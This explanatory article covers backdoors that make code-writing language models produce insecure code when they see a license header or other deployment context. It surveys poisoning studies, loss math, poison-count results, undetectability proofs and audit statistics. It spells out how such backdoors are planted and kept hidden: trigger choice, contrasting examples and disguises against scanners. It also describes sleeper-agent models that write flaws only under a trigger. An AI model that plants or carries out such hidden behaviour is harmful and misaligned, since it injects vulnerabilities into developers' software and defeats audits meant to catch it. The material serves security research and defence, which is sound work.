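# Backdoors that make language models write insecure code when they see a license header or other deployment context

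## What a context-triggered backdoor is

A backdoor in a language model is behavior that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. In a model that writes software, the hidden behavior can be writing code with a security flaw, and the trigger can be as ordinary as the license comment at the top of a company's source files. Researchers have built such models in the laboratory, but they disagree about whether anyone has deliberately put a backdoor of this kind in a publicly released model. The laboratory work does little to settle that question, which needs separate evidence.

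### The same request in two projects

Suppose two programmers ask the same code assistant for a web server function that takes a file name from a visitor and returns the file. Both work in Python with Flask, a common toolkit for web servers. Their code is identical, except that each file in one project has a line near the top that names the GNU General Public License and points to a file called license.txt.

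In the project without the license line, the assistant writes `send_from_directory`, a Flask function that serves files only from a folder the programmer has fixed. In the project with the line, it writes `send_file`. *TrojanPuzzle* (2023) explains that this is unsafe here because `send_file` accepts relative paths. A visitor can then request a file name that leads out of the intended folder and read files not meant for the public. This flaw is called path traversal, and it is number 22 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard numbered list of types of software flaw. The unsafe program still returns the right file to every honest visitor, so a programmer who tries it out will notice nothing. A reviewer may well let it pass too, because `send_file` is harmless when no visitor can influence the path.

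The case comes from *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024). The researchers trained a public code model on data in which they had planted examples. The largest version wrote the unsafe call in 73% of its completions when the license line was present and in 6% when it was absent.

### Why a comment changes the code

A license header is a comment at the top of a source file that states the file's copyright owner and terms of use. Companies and open-source projects tend to paste the same header into many files. Python, like other programming languages, ignores comments, so deleting the header doesn't change what the program does.

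A language model has no such skipping step. Software called a tokenizer cuts the whole input, comments included, into tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. The model converts each token into a list of numbers and computes from all of them a probability for every possible next token. The system draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If x is the input and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the completion, the probability of the completion is

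P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

and the license header is part of x in every factor. The two Flask functions both begin with "send_". The difference between a safe program and an unsafe one can therefore come down to the probabilities at the single point where the names part ways, and the header is among the things that can shift them.

This sensitivity to comments is usually useful. A comment may give a library's version or a function's purpose, and even a license header carries hints about whose code it is, how old it is and what conventions it follows. But a header can affect the model only if it is in the input. The models that Rubel and colleagues used could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a header at the top of a long file could be left out. Newer models accept far longer inputs, which largely removes this limit.

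Surrounding code can affect how secure a model's code is, even without a backdoor. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents, which are models that use tools to read files, run commands and edit a project on their own. The agents worked on 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. Within each pair, the task was the same and only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project differed. The agents produced secure code less often when that similar code was insecure, with an average gap of 35.4%. When the researchers asked the agents to explain their flawed choices, the agents attributed them to following other code in the project in 76.5% of cases. A license header contains no code to imitate, so a model that writes path traversal flaws under one header but not another must have learned the association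 in training, by design or by accident.

### Measuring a backdoor

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, gave an early formal definition. A backdoor is a pair of operations. One, t, changes an input x slightly by adding the trigger. The other, r, changes the normal output y into the output the attacker wants. If F is the model, the success rate of the backdoor is

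P[F(t(x)) = r(y)],

the probability that the model gives the attacker's output on an input with the trigger. In the Flask case, t adds the license line and r swaps `send_from_directory` for `send_file`.

Their experiments used models that guess a function's name from its contents. A model that writes code can answer the same request differently each time, so later researchers sample many outputs and count. Two rates matter:

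- The **attack success rate** is the share of outputs that contain the attacker's chosen flaw when the trigger is present.
- The **false-trigger rate** is the share of outputs that contain the flaw when the trigger is absent.

The model of Rubel and colleagues produced the chosen flaw 73% of the time with the trigger and 6% of the time without it. An attacker wants a wide gap between these rates, because ordinary testing would soon expose a model that wrote `send_file` 73% of the time for everybody. Researchers call the model a sleeper agent when its false-trigger rate is low enough to keep the backdoor hidden in ordinary use and testing. Both rates count only the chosen flaw, so an output that passes may still contain another vulnerability.

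### Secret strings and context triggers

In much of the research, the trigger is a string that would not normally appear in text. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) covers backdoors that respond to the word "SUDO" or to a fixed sequence of rare letter pairs. In one experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the training examples with insecure code had an odd marker in the user's request, and the examples with secure code did not. Someone has to type or insert such a string when the model is used. An attacker who is also the user can easily do this, for instance to make the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, which is the purpose of the "SUDO" backdoor. But it is a serious obstacle for an attacker who wants flaws in another company's product, because the programmers there have no reason to type the string.

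A context trigger gets around this because it is already part of the victim's normal input, such as a license header, company name, date or project, so victims unknowingly supply it themselves. The idea of targeting chosen developers with insecure suggestions dates back at least to *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), an early work on poisoned code completion. The attacker needs to know or guess which lines recur in the target's files. Anyone can look these up for open-source projects, and Rubel and colleagues point out that a company's name is often reliable enough. However, the attacker must choose the trigger before training and cannot switch the backdoor on and off afterwards.

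A backdoor trigger must be rare in normal operation, so that the model keeps working well and users do not become suspicious, according to the glossary of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A context trigger must also be common in one group's files, and license text can meet both conditions. The line in the Flask case occurred in 0.13% of the files in the dataset that Rubel and colleagues used, so a tester who drew 1,000 files at random would expect to see it about once, while a developer on a project that uses it might have it on screen all day.

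Widely used licenses are less suitable as triggers. The Apache License appeared in 8.24% of the same files (probably an overestimate, because the dataset favors permissive licenses), and a trigger that common doesn't target anyone in particular. It may also work less well. Rubel and colleagues found that a simple version of their attack worked poorly when the trigger was a very common comment, and they suspect that models have learned to ignore such text. If they are right, a company's own header makes a better trigger than a widely used license.

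License headers also suit an attacker because they are comments, which don't affect whether a program compiles or how it behaves. According to *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026), a trigger in code must leave the program able to compile and its behavior unchanged, or automated tools will filter it out. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi met that condition by inserting code that never has any effect.

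The license header is only one part of the deployment context, which is everything in a model's input that shows where, when and for whom it is working. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the agents' standing instructions included the user's location, and the trigger could be "Reykjavik" in that field. In *FloatDoor* (2026), the trigger is the computing platform that runs the model. The prompts are identical across platforms, so a user could not find the trigger by reading the input. Before its training on insecure code, the model already wrote flawed code in 11.8% of the tests. The backdoor raised that rate by about 37 percentage points on the target platform and by about 4 on the other one.

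### Who could plant one

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by what they control. For backdoors, the useful distinction is between attackers who control the training data and those who control the model itself.

Data poisoning means planting examples in training data that someone else will use. Developers train code models largely on public repositories, and anyone can publish a repository. The attacker needs examples that link the trigger to the flaw, and enough of them must survive the developer's filtering. The attacker does not need access to the model or the victim's computers, but cannot be sure that the files will end up in the training set or that the effect will last through later training. The developer may never discover the poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding poisoned examples in a large body of training data may be very difficult.

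Model poisoning means directly changing a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), by further training or editing, before others use the model. Many developers offer their models' weights for download, so an attacker can take a model, train a backdoor into it and publish the result as an improved version. *You Autocomplete Me* includes an attack of this type, which further trains a model on some files with the insecure choice and others with the secure one. The attacker picks every example and can measure both rates before release. Persuading the right people to download the altered copy instead of the original is probably the hard part. If they do, training it further themselves may not remove the backdoor, since *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) cites research in which poisoned models kept their backdoors after further training on clean data.

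A model's developer already has access to the data, the training run and the weights. To insert a backdoor, it would need a motive and the silence of any staff who knew. Outsiders would find this case hard to check. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, criticizes the lack of adequate transparency about the training data of code models. A backdoor in a company's official release would not prove that the company put it there, because poisoned data could have introduced it without anyone at the company knowing.

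### Prompt injection and ordinary insecure code

Prompt injection is a different attack that can have the same result. The attacker places an instruction in text that the model will process, such as a web page or a project file, and relies on the model to treat it like a request from its user. For example, someone could add a comment to a project telling coding assistants to use `send_file` for all downloads. A model that complies is following a written instruction, which anyone who opens the file can see. The license header contains no instruction. It is a cue that works only on a model trained to respond to it, so the same file has no such effect on another company's model. Deleting the injected comment ends the attack, but a backdoor remains in the model's weights after the license header is deleted, and any other file with that header can trigger it.

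Backdoors are harder to distinguish from prompt injection in coding agents. *Kerkoporta* (2026) notes that a trigger can also arrive in what the environment returns to the agent during a task. An attacker who can write into that material could therefore supply the trigger at run time. The attack is still a backdoor if the text works as a learned cue and contains no request.

Ordinary bad code, which every model sometimes writes, is the easiest thing to mistake for a backdoor. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six leading agents 450 programming tasks whose descriptions never mentioned security. The agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that both worked and passed the security tests in only 16.4% to 25.1%. Everyday programming would give better results, because the researchers built each task around a real vulnerability and favored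 difficult ones. The security company Veracode (2026) reported an average pass rate of 62% on its own security tests. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, notes that Veracode has not explained how it weights that average and sells tools for finding such flaws.

With ordinary rates like these, one insecure answer in a file with a particular header is very weak evidence of a backdoor. A tester has to run the same task many times with and without the header and compare the rates. Even a clear difference doesn't prove there is a backdoor, because the agents that Sun and colleagues tested also wrote less secure code in some contexts than in others without a planted backdoor.

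## How training ties insecure code to a context, and what theory says about finding it

A model learns to link a flaw to a license header the same way it learns everything else, by predicting text. The attacker only has to arrange the training examples so that the header helps predict the flaw.

### The training objective

During training, the model predicts the next token, and software computes a loss, a number that measures how poor the predictions were. The usual loss for one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that followed. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. The software then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next batch of examples.

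Consider only the places in the training data where the code could continue in an insecure or a secure way, such as with `send_file` or `send_from_directory`. Some of these examples have the license header in their input and others don't. The average loss is

L = −s × [a log p + (1 − a) log(1 − p)] − (1 − s) × [b log q + (1 − b) log(1 − q)]

where

- s is the share of examples that contain the header;
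- a is the share of insecure completions among the examples with the header, and b is the same share among those without it;
- p is the probability that the model gives to the insecure completion when the header is present, and q is that probability when it is absent.

The attacker influences s, a and b by planting examples, while training changes only p and q. Because p appears only in the first bracket and q only in the second, a model that can tell files with the header from files without it can minimize each bracket separately. The first is lowest when a/p = (1 − a)/(1 − p), which gives p = a, and the second is lowest when q = b. The model with the lowest loss therefore estimates the probability of insecure code separately for the two kinds of file.

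Suppose that half of the examples have the header, and exactly those examples are insecure. A model that ignores the header can do no better than give each completion a probability of 50%, for an average loss of about 0.69. Using the header can bring the loss close to zero. In a real training set the header is rare, so using it reduces the average loss only slightly, but the few examples that contain it still move the weights in a consistent direction.

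A context trigger can be less reliable for the attacker than an invented string. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi describe poisoned training data as a mixture, in which a random example comes from the poisoned part with probability ε and from the clean part with probability 1 − ε. An invented string never occurs in the clean part, so a, the share of files with the trigger that contain the flaw, can be 100%. A real license header also occurs in the victims' own published files, where the code may well be secure. If 250 planted files show the insecure choice under the header and 750 genuine files show the secure one, a is 25%, and the model that best fits this data writes the flaw a quarter of the time.

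An attacker who trains the model directly can avoid this dilution and aim straight for the desired behavior. Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, used the formatting style of a programmer's code as the trigger. They wrote the attacker's goal as finding the model that maximizes

P[flaw | trigger present] + P[no flaw | trigger absent],

which is the attack success rate plus one minus the false-trigger rate. A model that always writes the flaw scores 1, and so does a model that never writes it. Only a model that separates the two cases can approach the maximum of 2. The attack succeeded in up to 95% of cases with the trigger, for a flaw called improper input validation (CWE-20).

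The formulas describe the best possible model, which training may not reach. Tran and colleagues found that ordinary code models did not recognize formatting styles, so they first trained the model to continue code in the style of its input, then tied the flaw to one style. A license header probably does not need this first step, because it is a fixed sequence of tokens.

### Why contrasting examples matter

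If the attacker plants only insecure examples, all with the header, the training data may contain few cases of the same choice without it, so little keeps q low. The model can fit the planted examples just as well by learning to always write this function insecurely, and then the flaw also appears in code without the header.

To confine the insecure code to one context, an attacker can plant contrasting examples, which show the secure choice where the cue is absent. *You Autocomplete Me* tested attacks with and without a target. An untargeted attack made an insecure encryption mode the model's top suggestion in 100% of cases across all projects, up from 0%. A targeted attack with contrasting examples made it the top suggestion in 73% of cases in the targeted project and almost never elsewhere.

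Contrasting examples can also make the model safer outside the target project. One case study targeted Remi, a library for building web interfaces, and the flaw was an outdated protocol for encrypted connections. Poisoning raised the model's confidence in that protocol from 6.0% to 98.2% in Remi. In files from other projects, its confidence fell from 12.4% to 0.7%, though there were only four such files. Someone who compared the original and poisoned models on ordinary projects would have concluded that the poisoned one was more secure.

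The model may also learn the wrong cue, because using any feature that separates the insecure examples from the secure ones lowers the loss. If the insecure examples were also shorter, the model could learn to write flaws in short files. *You Autocomplete Me* reduced this risk by building both groups from copies of the same files. The model could still have memorized particular lines from the target instead of the project's name, so the paper also tested it with new files added to the target and confirmed that the name was enough.

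Models pick up accidental cues without any attacker. *Securing Code Understanding* looked for such "natural backdoors" in normally trained code models, across 44 combinations of model, task and target output, and found that they were widespread, though weaker than planted ones. Skewed training data was one cause, while changes to the training procedure made little difference. Most of the tasks involved analyzing code, so the results may not apply to models that write it. But a model could plausibly write worse code under a company's header merely because the company's published code was poor.

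*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off harmful answers in backdoored models. Longer triggers seem to misfire less often. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), one-word triggers misfired on 0.8% to 1.2% of ordinary queries, depending on the model, and two-word triggers on 0.2% to 0.3%. A license header is much longer, but other headers may share most of its wording and so might also set off the backdoor.

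### How many poisoned documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on what percentage of the training data they make up. Researchers used to express the amount an attacker needs as a percentage, which suggested that large models would be hard to poison because they train on so much text.

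They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. For the two smaller sizes, they also trained versions with half and twice as much clean text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

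The attack was meant to teach models a harmless behavior, producing gibberish after a trigger string. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, the trigger and random tokens. The researchers had the models continue 300 excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how improbable their tokens are. An increase of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

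Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in smaller experiments. In one, they further trained an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they trained the publicly available Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful questions only when the trigger was present, using equal numbers of harmful questions with the trigger, which were answered, and without it, which were refused. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success.

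The researchers note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution by clean text. Another likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it does little to undo the association. This second reason would not apply to a license header that appears in many genuine files.

There are further reasons to doubt that 250 documents would be enough to plant insecure code. A useful flaw has to sit inside code that otherwise works, which is harder to produce than gibberish. Anthropic says the team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training, while vulnerable code can be measured reliably only after the model has been trained to generate code. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behavior such as backdoored code, which earlier researchers had found harder to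 achieve. The study didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

For comparison, Tran and colleagues trained on 13,638 to 32,706 samples for each type of flaw, though they were not looking for the minimum. The 250-document result is good evidence that the amount of poisoned data need not grow with model size, but it is a poor estimate of how many files a license-header backdoor would take.

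### What cryptography can hide

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are undetectable, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell the altered model from an honestly trained one. They studied classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. The attacker trains the classifier and keeps a secret key, which lets the attacker change any input very slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer.

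Their proof for black-box testers, who can only submit inputs and read the outputs, works for any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which are produced with a secret key and checked with a public key. The attacker adds a small component to the model that treats one part of every input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component determines the output. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the secret key, so no feasible amount of testing will find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

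A white-box tester sees everything, including the weights and the training data. For this setting Goldwasser and colleagues have a proof only for special, simple networks. The main one computes

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))),

where x is the input, the gᵢ and bᵢ are random numbers that stay fixed, and training sets only the wᵢ. The attacker follows the training procedure faithfully but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to x then flips the sign of every cosine, and with it the answer. Telling these numbers from honest random ones would require solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

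Neither proof covers a backdoor triggered by a license header. The black-box proof depends on a trigger that only the holder of the key can produce, whereas anyone who has seen a license header can put it in a file and observe the flaw. The definition also requires triggered inputs to be vanishingly rare among normal ones, and a header in 0.13% of files is too common. Goldwasser and colleagues write that backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably be detectable in white-box testing, because poisoning tends to leave statistical traces inside the model.

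Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) later extended the theory in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, with a white-box construction that covers language models. It requires even honest developers to scramble their finished models with indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method for making a program unreadable without changing what it does. The paper calls its constructions "purely theoretical", and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) still describes this kind of obfuscation as impractical.

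Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a stronger kind of undetectability for networks with many layers. The honest and backdoored models are so close statistically that even unlimited computing power would hardly help a tester who has only the finished model. The result holds only if the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input and the later layers don't stretch or shrink distances too much. The backdoor's effect is also different, as it lets the attacker find pairs of very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the 2022 cosine construction, where people without the key can find manipulated inputs at least as strong as those the key provides.

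No one seems to have a white-box proof for an ordinary trained language model. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), which adapts the approach to modern image networks, notes that a full proof would probably require a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed, and that this remains an open problem.

For backdoors planted through training examples, the most relevant result favors the defender. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) observes that any procedure that plants a trigger condition from labeled examples also learns that condition. A defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used could therefore run the same training and get a model that recognizes triggers about as well as the backdoored model does. This means an attacker cannot use examples to plant a condition that is too hard for the defender to learn from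 them.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger condition depended on one secret position in the list, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the condition depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sets of models were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing. The backdoored models here had memorized most of their training examples but had not learned a rule that worked on new ones.

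The result does not cover backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights. More importantly, the defender needs examples already labeled as triggers or non-triggers. Kaneko treats getting these examples as a separate question and acknowledges that access to the weights alone does not provide them. For a license-header backdoor, getting them is most of the problem, because a defender who has a few files in which the header sets off the flaw should be able to work out the condition fairly easily.

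### What a random audit would catch

A license-header backdoor doesn't need cryptography to escape a routine test. Suppose a tester has a model complete code in 1,000 randomly chosen files, and 0.13% of files carry the header, which is how often Rubel and colleagues found their license line. Each file lacks the header with probability 0.9987, so the probability that all 1,000 lack it is

0.9987^1000 ≈ 0.27.

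The test would include no files with the header about 27% of the time, and at most two about 86% of the time. The tester would need about 2,300 files for a 95% chance of including at least one with the header.

The real odds are worse, because the file must also involve the choice that the backdoor affects. One project targeted in *You Autocomplete Me* had a distinctive comment pattern that appeared in about 0.1% of other projects and files, and only 2% of projects contained code that chose the relevant encryption mode. If the two are independent, they occur together in about 2 cases per 100,000, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain no such case 98% of the time. A company's internal header may not appear in any public file, so a sample of public code might never include it.

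Even a few hits would not stand out in the total. At the rates from the Flask case, 73% insecure with the header and 6% without, and on the generous assumption that every file calls for the choice, the tester should expect about 60 insecure completions from files without the header and about one from files with it. Chance alone typically moves the total by seven or eight in either direction. A tester who looked only at the total would need about 300,000 files before the backdoor's contribution reached twice the typical random variation, and would also have to know precisely the insecure rate to expect without a backdoor.

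Sorting the results by header would help only somewhat, because a tester with no particular header in mind would also have to consider author names, imported libraries, dates and many other features. If the sample includes two files with the header, a model writing insecure code at its ordinary rate would do so in both only 0.36% of the time (0.06 × 0.06). But among 300 features that each occur in two files, about one would show the same result by chance.

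A tester who already suspects the header, by contrast, can run 20 suitable tasks with it and the same 20 without it, and should get about 15 insecure completions with the header and one without. But *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) notes that nothing in a backdoored model's ordinary behavior reveals the trigger, so a tester would have to guess it. Guessing is at least feasible for open-source license headers and well-known company names, which a tester can look up as easily as an attacker can.

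## Poisoning experiments that used license text and file headers as triggers

*You Autocomplete Me*, by Roei Schuster, Congzheng Song, Eran Tromer and Vitaly Shmatikov, appears to be the first paper to tie insecure completions to lines at the top of a file. Other research on backdoors in code models at the time assumed an attacker who edits the model's input, such as a malware author trying to fool a detector. Schuster and colleagues wanted to affect code that the attacker never touches, so they needed triggers already present in the code's context.

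### Choosing a trigger from the top of a file

The researchers looked for triggers at the top of each file because the completion models of the time read only the code before the cursor. They collected names and short passages from the first 15% of each file that recurred in the target's files but did not appear in a random sample of other people's. Google's copyright line could identify a company, a line with a developer's name and email address could identify a person, and an import of a project's own module could identify the project. In Sugar Tensor, a small machine learning library, the same author line appeared in 92% of the files.

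Not every project had such a convenient line. Among more than 200 open-source projects, three features were enough to cover over half of a project's files in about 60% of cases when features could include comments, and in about 50% when they could not. For almost every project, fewer than 1% of 1,000 files drawn from other projects contained any of its features. A company that puts the same header on all its files would presumably be an easier target than the typical open-source project.

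One of their three case studies used a trigger similar to a license header. Every file in NetEase, a tool for downloading music, starts with a comment block that includes the project's name. The tool encrypts its requests, and the attack made the model suggest ECB, an insecure encryption mode that leaves patterns visible because it turns identical blocks of data into identical blocks of ciphertext. In the NetEase file, the probability the model assigned to ECB rose from 3.8% before the attack to 100% afterwards, while the average for four files from other projects fell from 5.6% to zero.

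### Three flaws and two ways to plant them

For a larger test, Schuster and colleagues used ECB and two other flaws: SSLv3, the outdated protocol from the Remi case, and a low iteration count in password-based encryption, which lets an attacker guess passwords quickly. They took real project files, inserted lines containing one of these flaws at random places, and left the identifying features in place. The model was a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that they had trained on 2,800 popular Python projects.

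They compared model poisoning, which alters a finished model, with data poisoning, in which they added their examples to the 2,800 projects and trained a model from scratch. The table shows how often the insecure option was the model's top suggestion.

| Flaw | Target, before | Model poisoning: target | Model poisoning: elsewhere | Data poisoning: target | Data poisoning: elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
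| ECB mode | 0% | 73.6% | 0.3% | 49.5% | 22.0% |
| SSLv3 | about 3% | 69.6% | 0.8% | 46.3% | 25.0% |
| Low iteration count | under 1% | 71.5% | 0.1% | 37.7% | 25.4% |

The study's best-known result, the rise of ECB from 0% to about 73%, therefore applies to an attacker who controls the model. An attacker who could only plant files got a much less selective backdoor. It suggested ECB to 22% of developers outside the targeted projects, so it would soon be noticed. For the low iteration count, the poisoned models' average confidence in the flaw was 39.8% in the targeted projects and 36.8% in all the others.

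The researchers don't explain the leak. A plausible reason is that writing the flaw more often everywhere lowers the training loss on the planted files, and a model trained on those files only briefly, among a great many others, may not learn to limit the flaw to files with the trigger. The data poisoning figures also come from just three projects per flaw, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

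Each of these data-poisoned models contained three backdoors, each for a different project and a different flaw. One model could in principle behave differently for each of several customers.

### Models that ignore comments

The second model in the study was Pythia, which Microsoft had deployed in its Visual Studio programming tools. Before code reaches Pythia, software converts it into a syntax tree, a representation of the program's structure that omits comments. License headers are comments, so they never reach the model and cannot act as triggers in training or in use.

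This protects only against triggers in comments. Schuster and colleagues switched to features in the code itself, such as imports. Their data poisoning made SSLv3 the top suggestion in 96.7% of cases in the targeted projects and 11.7% elsewhere. The same attack failed completely on Pythia when the intended suggestion was ECB.

A model that ignores comments also loses information. Pythia's top five suggestions included the right answer 88.5% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the GPT-2 model, although the two differ in many other ways. A tool built on a modern model could get some of Pythia's protection by deleting license headers before passing a file to the model. But a company's name usually also appears in its imports and folder names, which are harder to remove.

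### TrojanPuzzle and the cost of disguise

*TrojanPuzzle*, by Hojjat Aghakhani and colleagues, connects this early work to the license experiments. It moved the attack from models that complete a single word to Salesforce's CodeGen models, which write whole passages of code. It also introduced most of the flaws that later researchers tested, including path traversal.

The triggers were import lines. For cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in other visitors' browsers, the import appeared in 98% of the files where the flaw was possible. Such a trigger activates for nearly everyone who does a certain task, so the experiments provide little evidence about targeting one company or project.

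Attackers can disguise poisoned examples so that code scanners do not flag them, but the disguise makes the flaw harder for the model to learn. Aghakhani and colleagues poisoned 160 of 80,000 training files, or 0.2%, and asked the model for ten completions of each test file. With undisguised examples, the model wrote the chosen flaw at least once for about 42% of the files, averaged over four flaws. With the most heavily disguised examples, the figure was about 20%.

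Cross-site scripting was the hardest flaw to plant, and the researchers suggest this is because the insecure code for it is rare. They found it only 7 times in 18,310 public projects, compared with 504 times for path traversal and 87 times for unsafe deserialization. Deserialization means turning stored text back into data, and the unsafe version can run code hidden in the text. The attacks worked best for path traversal and unsafe deserialization. Raising the probability of code a model has often seen is probably easier than teaching it code it has hardly ever seen.

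### The GPL experiment

Rubel and colleagues made license text the main trigger. They used the one-line comment from the Flask case, which names the GNU General Public License (GPL).

The researchers used three CodeGen models, with 350 million, 2 billion and 6 billion parameters. They trained each one further on about 3 gigabytes of public Python code from 2021, to imitate a company specializing a general model in Python. Poisoned examples made up 2% of the training data. The researchers made them from only 40 real files for each flaw, and left some copies unaltered to help the models keep writing secure code when the trigger line was absent.

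To test a model, they usually took 120 other files that contained the secure choice, cut each one off just before that choice, and had the model continue. They sampled ten completions per file with the license line and ten without it, for 2,400 completions per flaw and model. The table shows the share that contained the chosen flaw, first without the license line and then with it.

| Flaw | 350 million | 2 billion | 6 billion |
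|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 7% → 64% | 7% → 77% | 6% → 73% |
| Weak cipher mode, ECB (CWE-327) | 5% → 57% | 9% → 69% | 12% → 13% |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | 5% → 41% | 3% → 14% | 1% → 12% |
| Missing certificate check (CWE-295) | 5% → 17% | 4% → 15% | 11% → 22% |
| Too few rounds of password hashing (CWE-916) | 1% → 1% | 1% → 1% | 1% → 0% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 1% → 1% | 0% → 1% | 0% → 0% |

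The path traversal attack clearly succeeded at every size. It is also better evidence for data poisoning than the 2020 study, because the flaw stayed rare when the license line was absent. A CodeGen model that the researchers trained only on clean data wrote the same flaw in 5% of completions, so the false-trigger rates of 6% and 7% are close to normal.

The researchers set a demanding standard for calling an effect significant. Roughly, they counted a file as insecure with the trigger only if at least seven of its ten completions had the flaw, but as insecure without the trigger if at least two did. The effect met this standard for path traversal on all three models, for the weak cipher mode on the two smaller ones, and for unsafe deserialization only on the smallest.

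A result that fails this test can still matter to a victim. On the largest model, only 12% of completions had the deserialization flaw when the license line was present, but 38% of files got it at least once in ten tries, compared with 11% of files when the line was absent. A programmer who accepts many suggestions over months would probably accept some flawed ones. But an attacker can exploit a flawed completion only if the programmer accepts it, and many of these flaws are dangerous only if an outsider can control the data that reaches them.

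### Why some flaws took hold and others did not

Rubel and colleagues explain the failure of cross-site scripting and the weak result for certificate checks as *TrojanPuzzle* does. In both cases, the insecure version is rare code for a common task, so the planted examples have to overcome the model's strong tendency to write the usual version. Rubel and colleagues also note that some flaws replace a whole function while others change a single setting, but they did not study how much this matters.

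The attack on password hashing failed because the flaw is a small number, and the researchers found it hard to disguise small numbers from a scanner in a way the model could still learn. The failure shows a limit of their disguise and is little evidence that password-hashing code is hard to poison, since Schuster and colleagues easily planted a nearly identical flaw with undisguised examples.

The differences between model sizes are harder to explain. The weak cipher mode backdoor had the second-strongest result on the 2-billion-parameter model but no effect on the largest. The researchers had fitted the disguise to the smallest model and reused it for the others. They believe this mattered only marginally, but they did not test a version fitted to each model. With only three models and one training run reported for each combination, the table does not show that larger models are more or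 less resistant to such backdoors, and path traversal worked about equally well on all three.

The study did not test undisguised examples with the license trigger because it focused on attacks that scanners would miss. An attacker who trains the model directly doesn't need to evade a scanner, and would probably do better than the table suggests, given the gap that *TrojanPuzzle* found between plain and disguised examples.

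### Apache, MIT and copyright notices

Rubel and colleagues also tried three widely used texts as triggers, with a simpler disguise that restricted which text could go with which flaw.

The Apache License worked about as well as the GPL line for path traversal. With the license present, the flaw appeared in 66%, 37% and 67% of completions, from the smallest model to the largest, against 5% to 7% without it. Very few genuine files can dilute the association between the license and the flaw, even though the license is common, because only files that involve the same choice of function can do so. When Aghakhani and colleagues searched 2.2 gigabytes of Python code for the secure Flask function, they found 88 files.

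One attack used a copyright notice with the year 2023 to trigger password hashing with too few rounds. The flaw appeared in 68% of completions on the smallest model but in only 2% and 19% on the larger ones, and almost never without the notice. The researchers read the completions and found that the larger models often set the number of rounds to 2023 instead of the 20 the attacker intended, so these models had apparently still learned to react to the notice.

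The MIT License was the trigger for SQL injection, a flaw that lets an outsider alter a program's database queries. This attack failed on every model. The highest rate of SQL injection with the license was 6%, compared with 4% without it.

These experiments included a control to test whether license text changes the security of the code by itself. After training on clean data, the smallest model produced a path traversal flaw in 5% of completions without the Apache License and 3% with it. The license did not make the flaw more likely there, so the large difference in the poisoned models must come from the planted examples.

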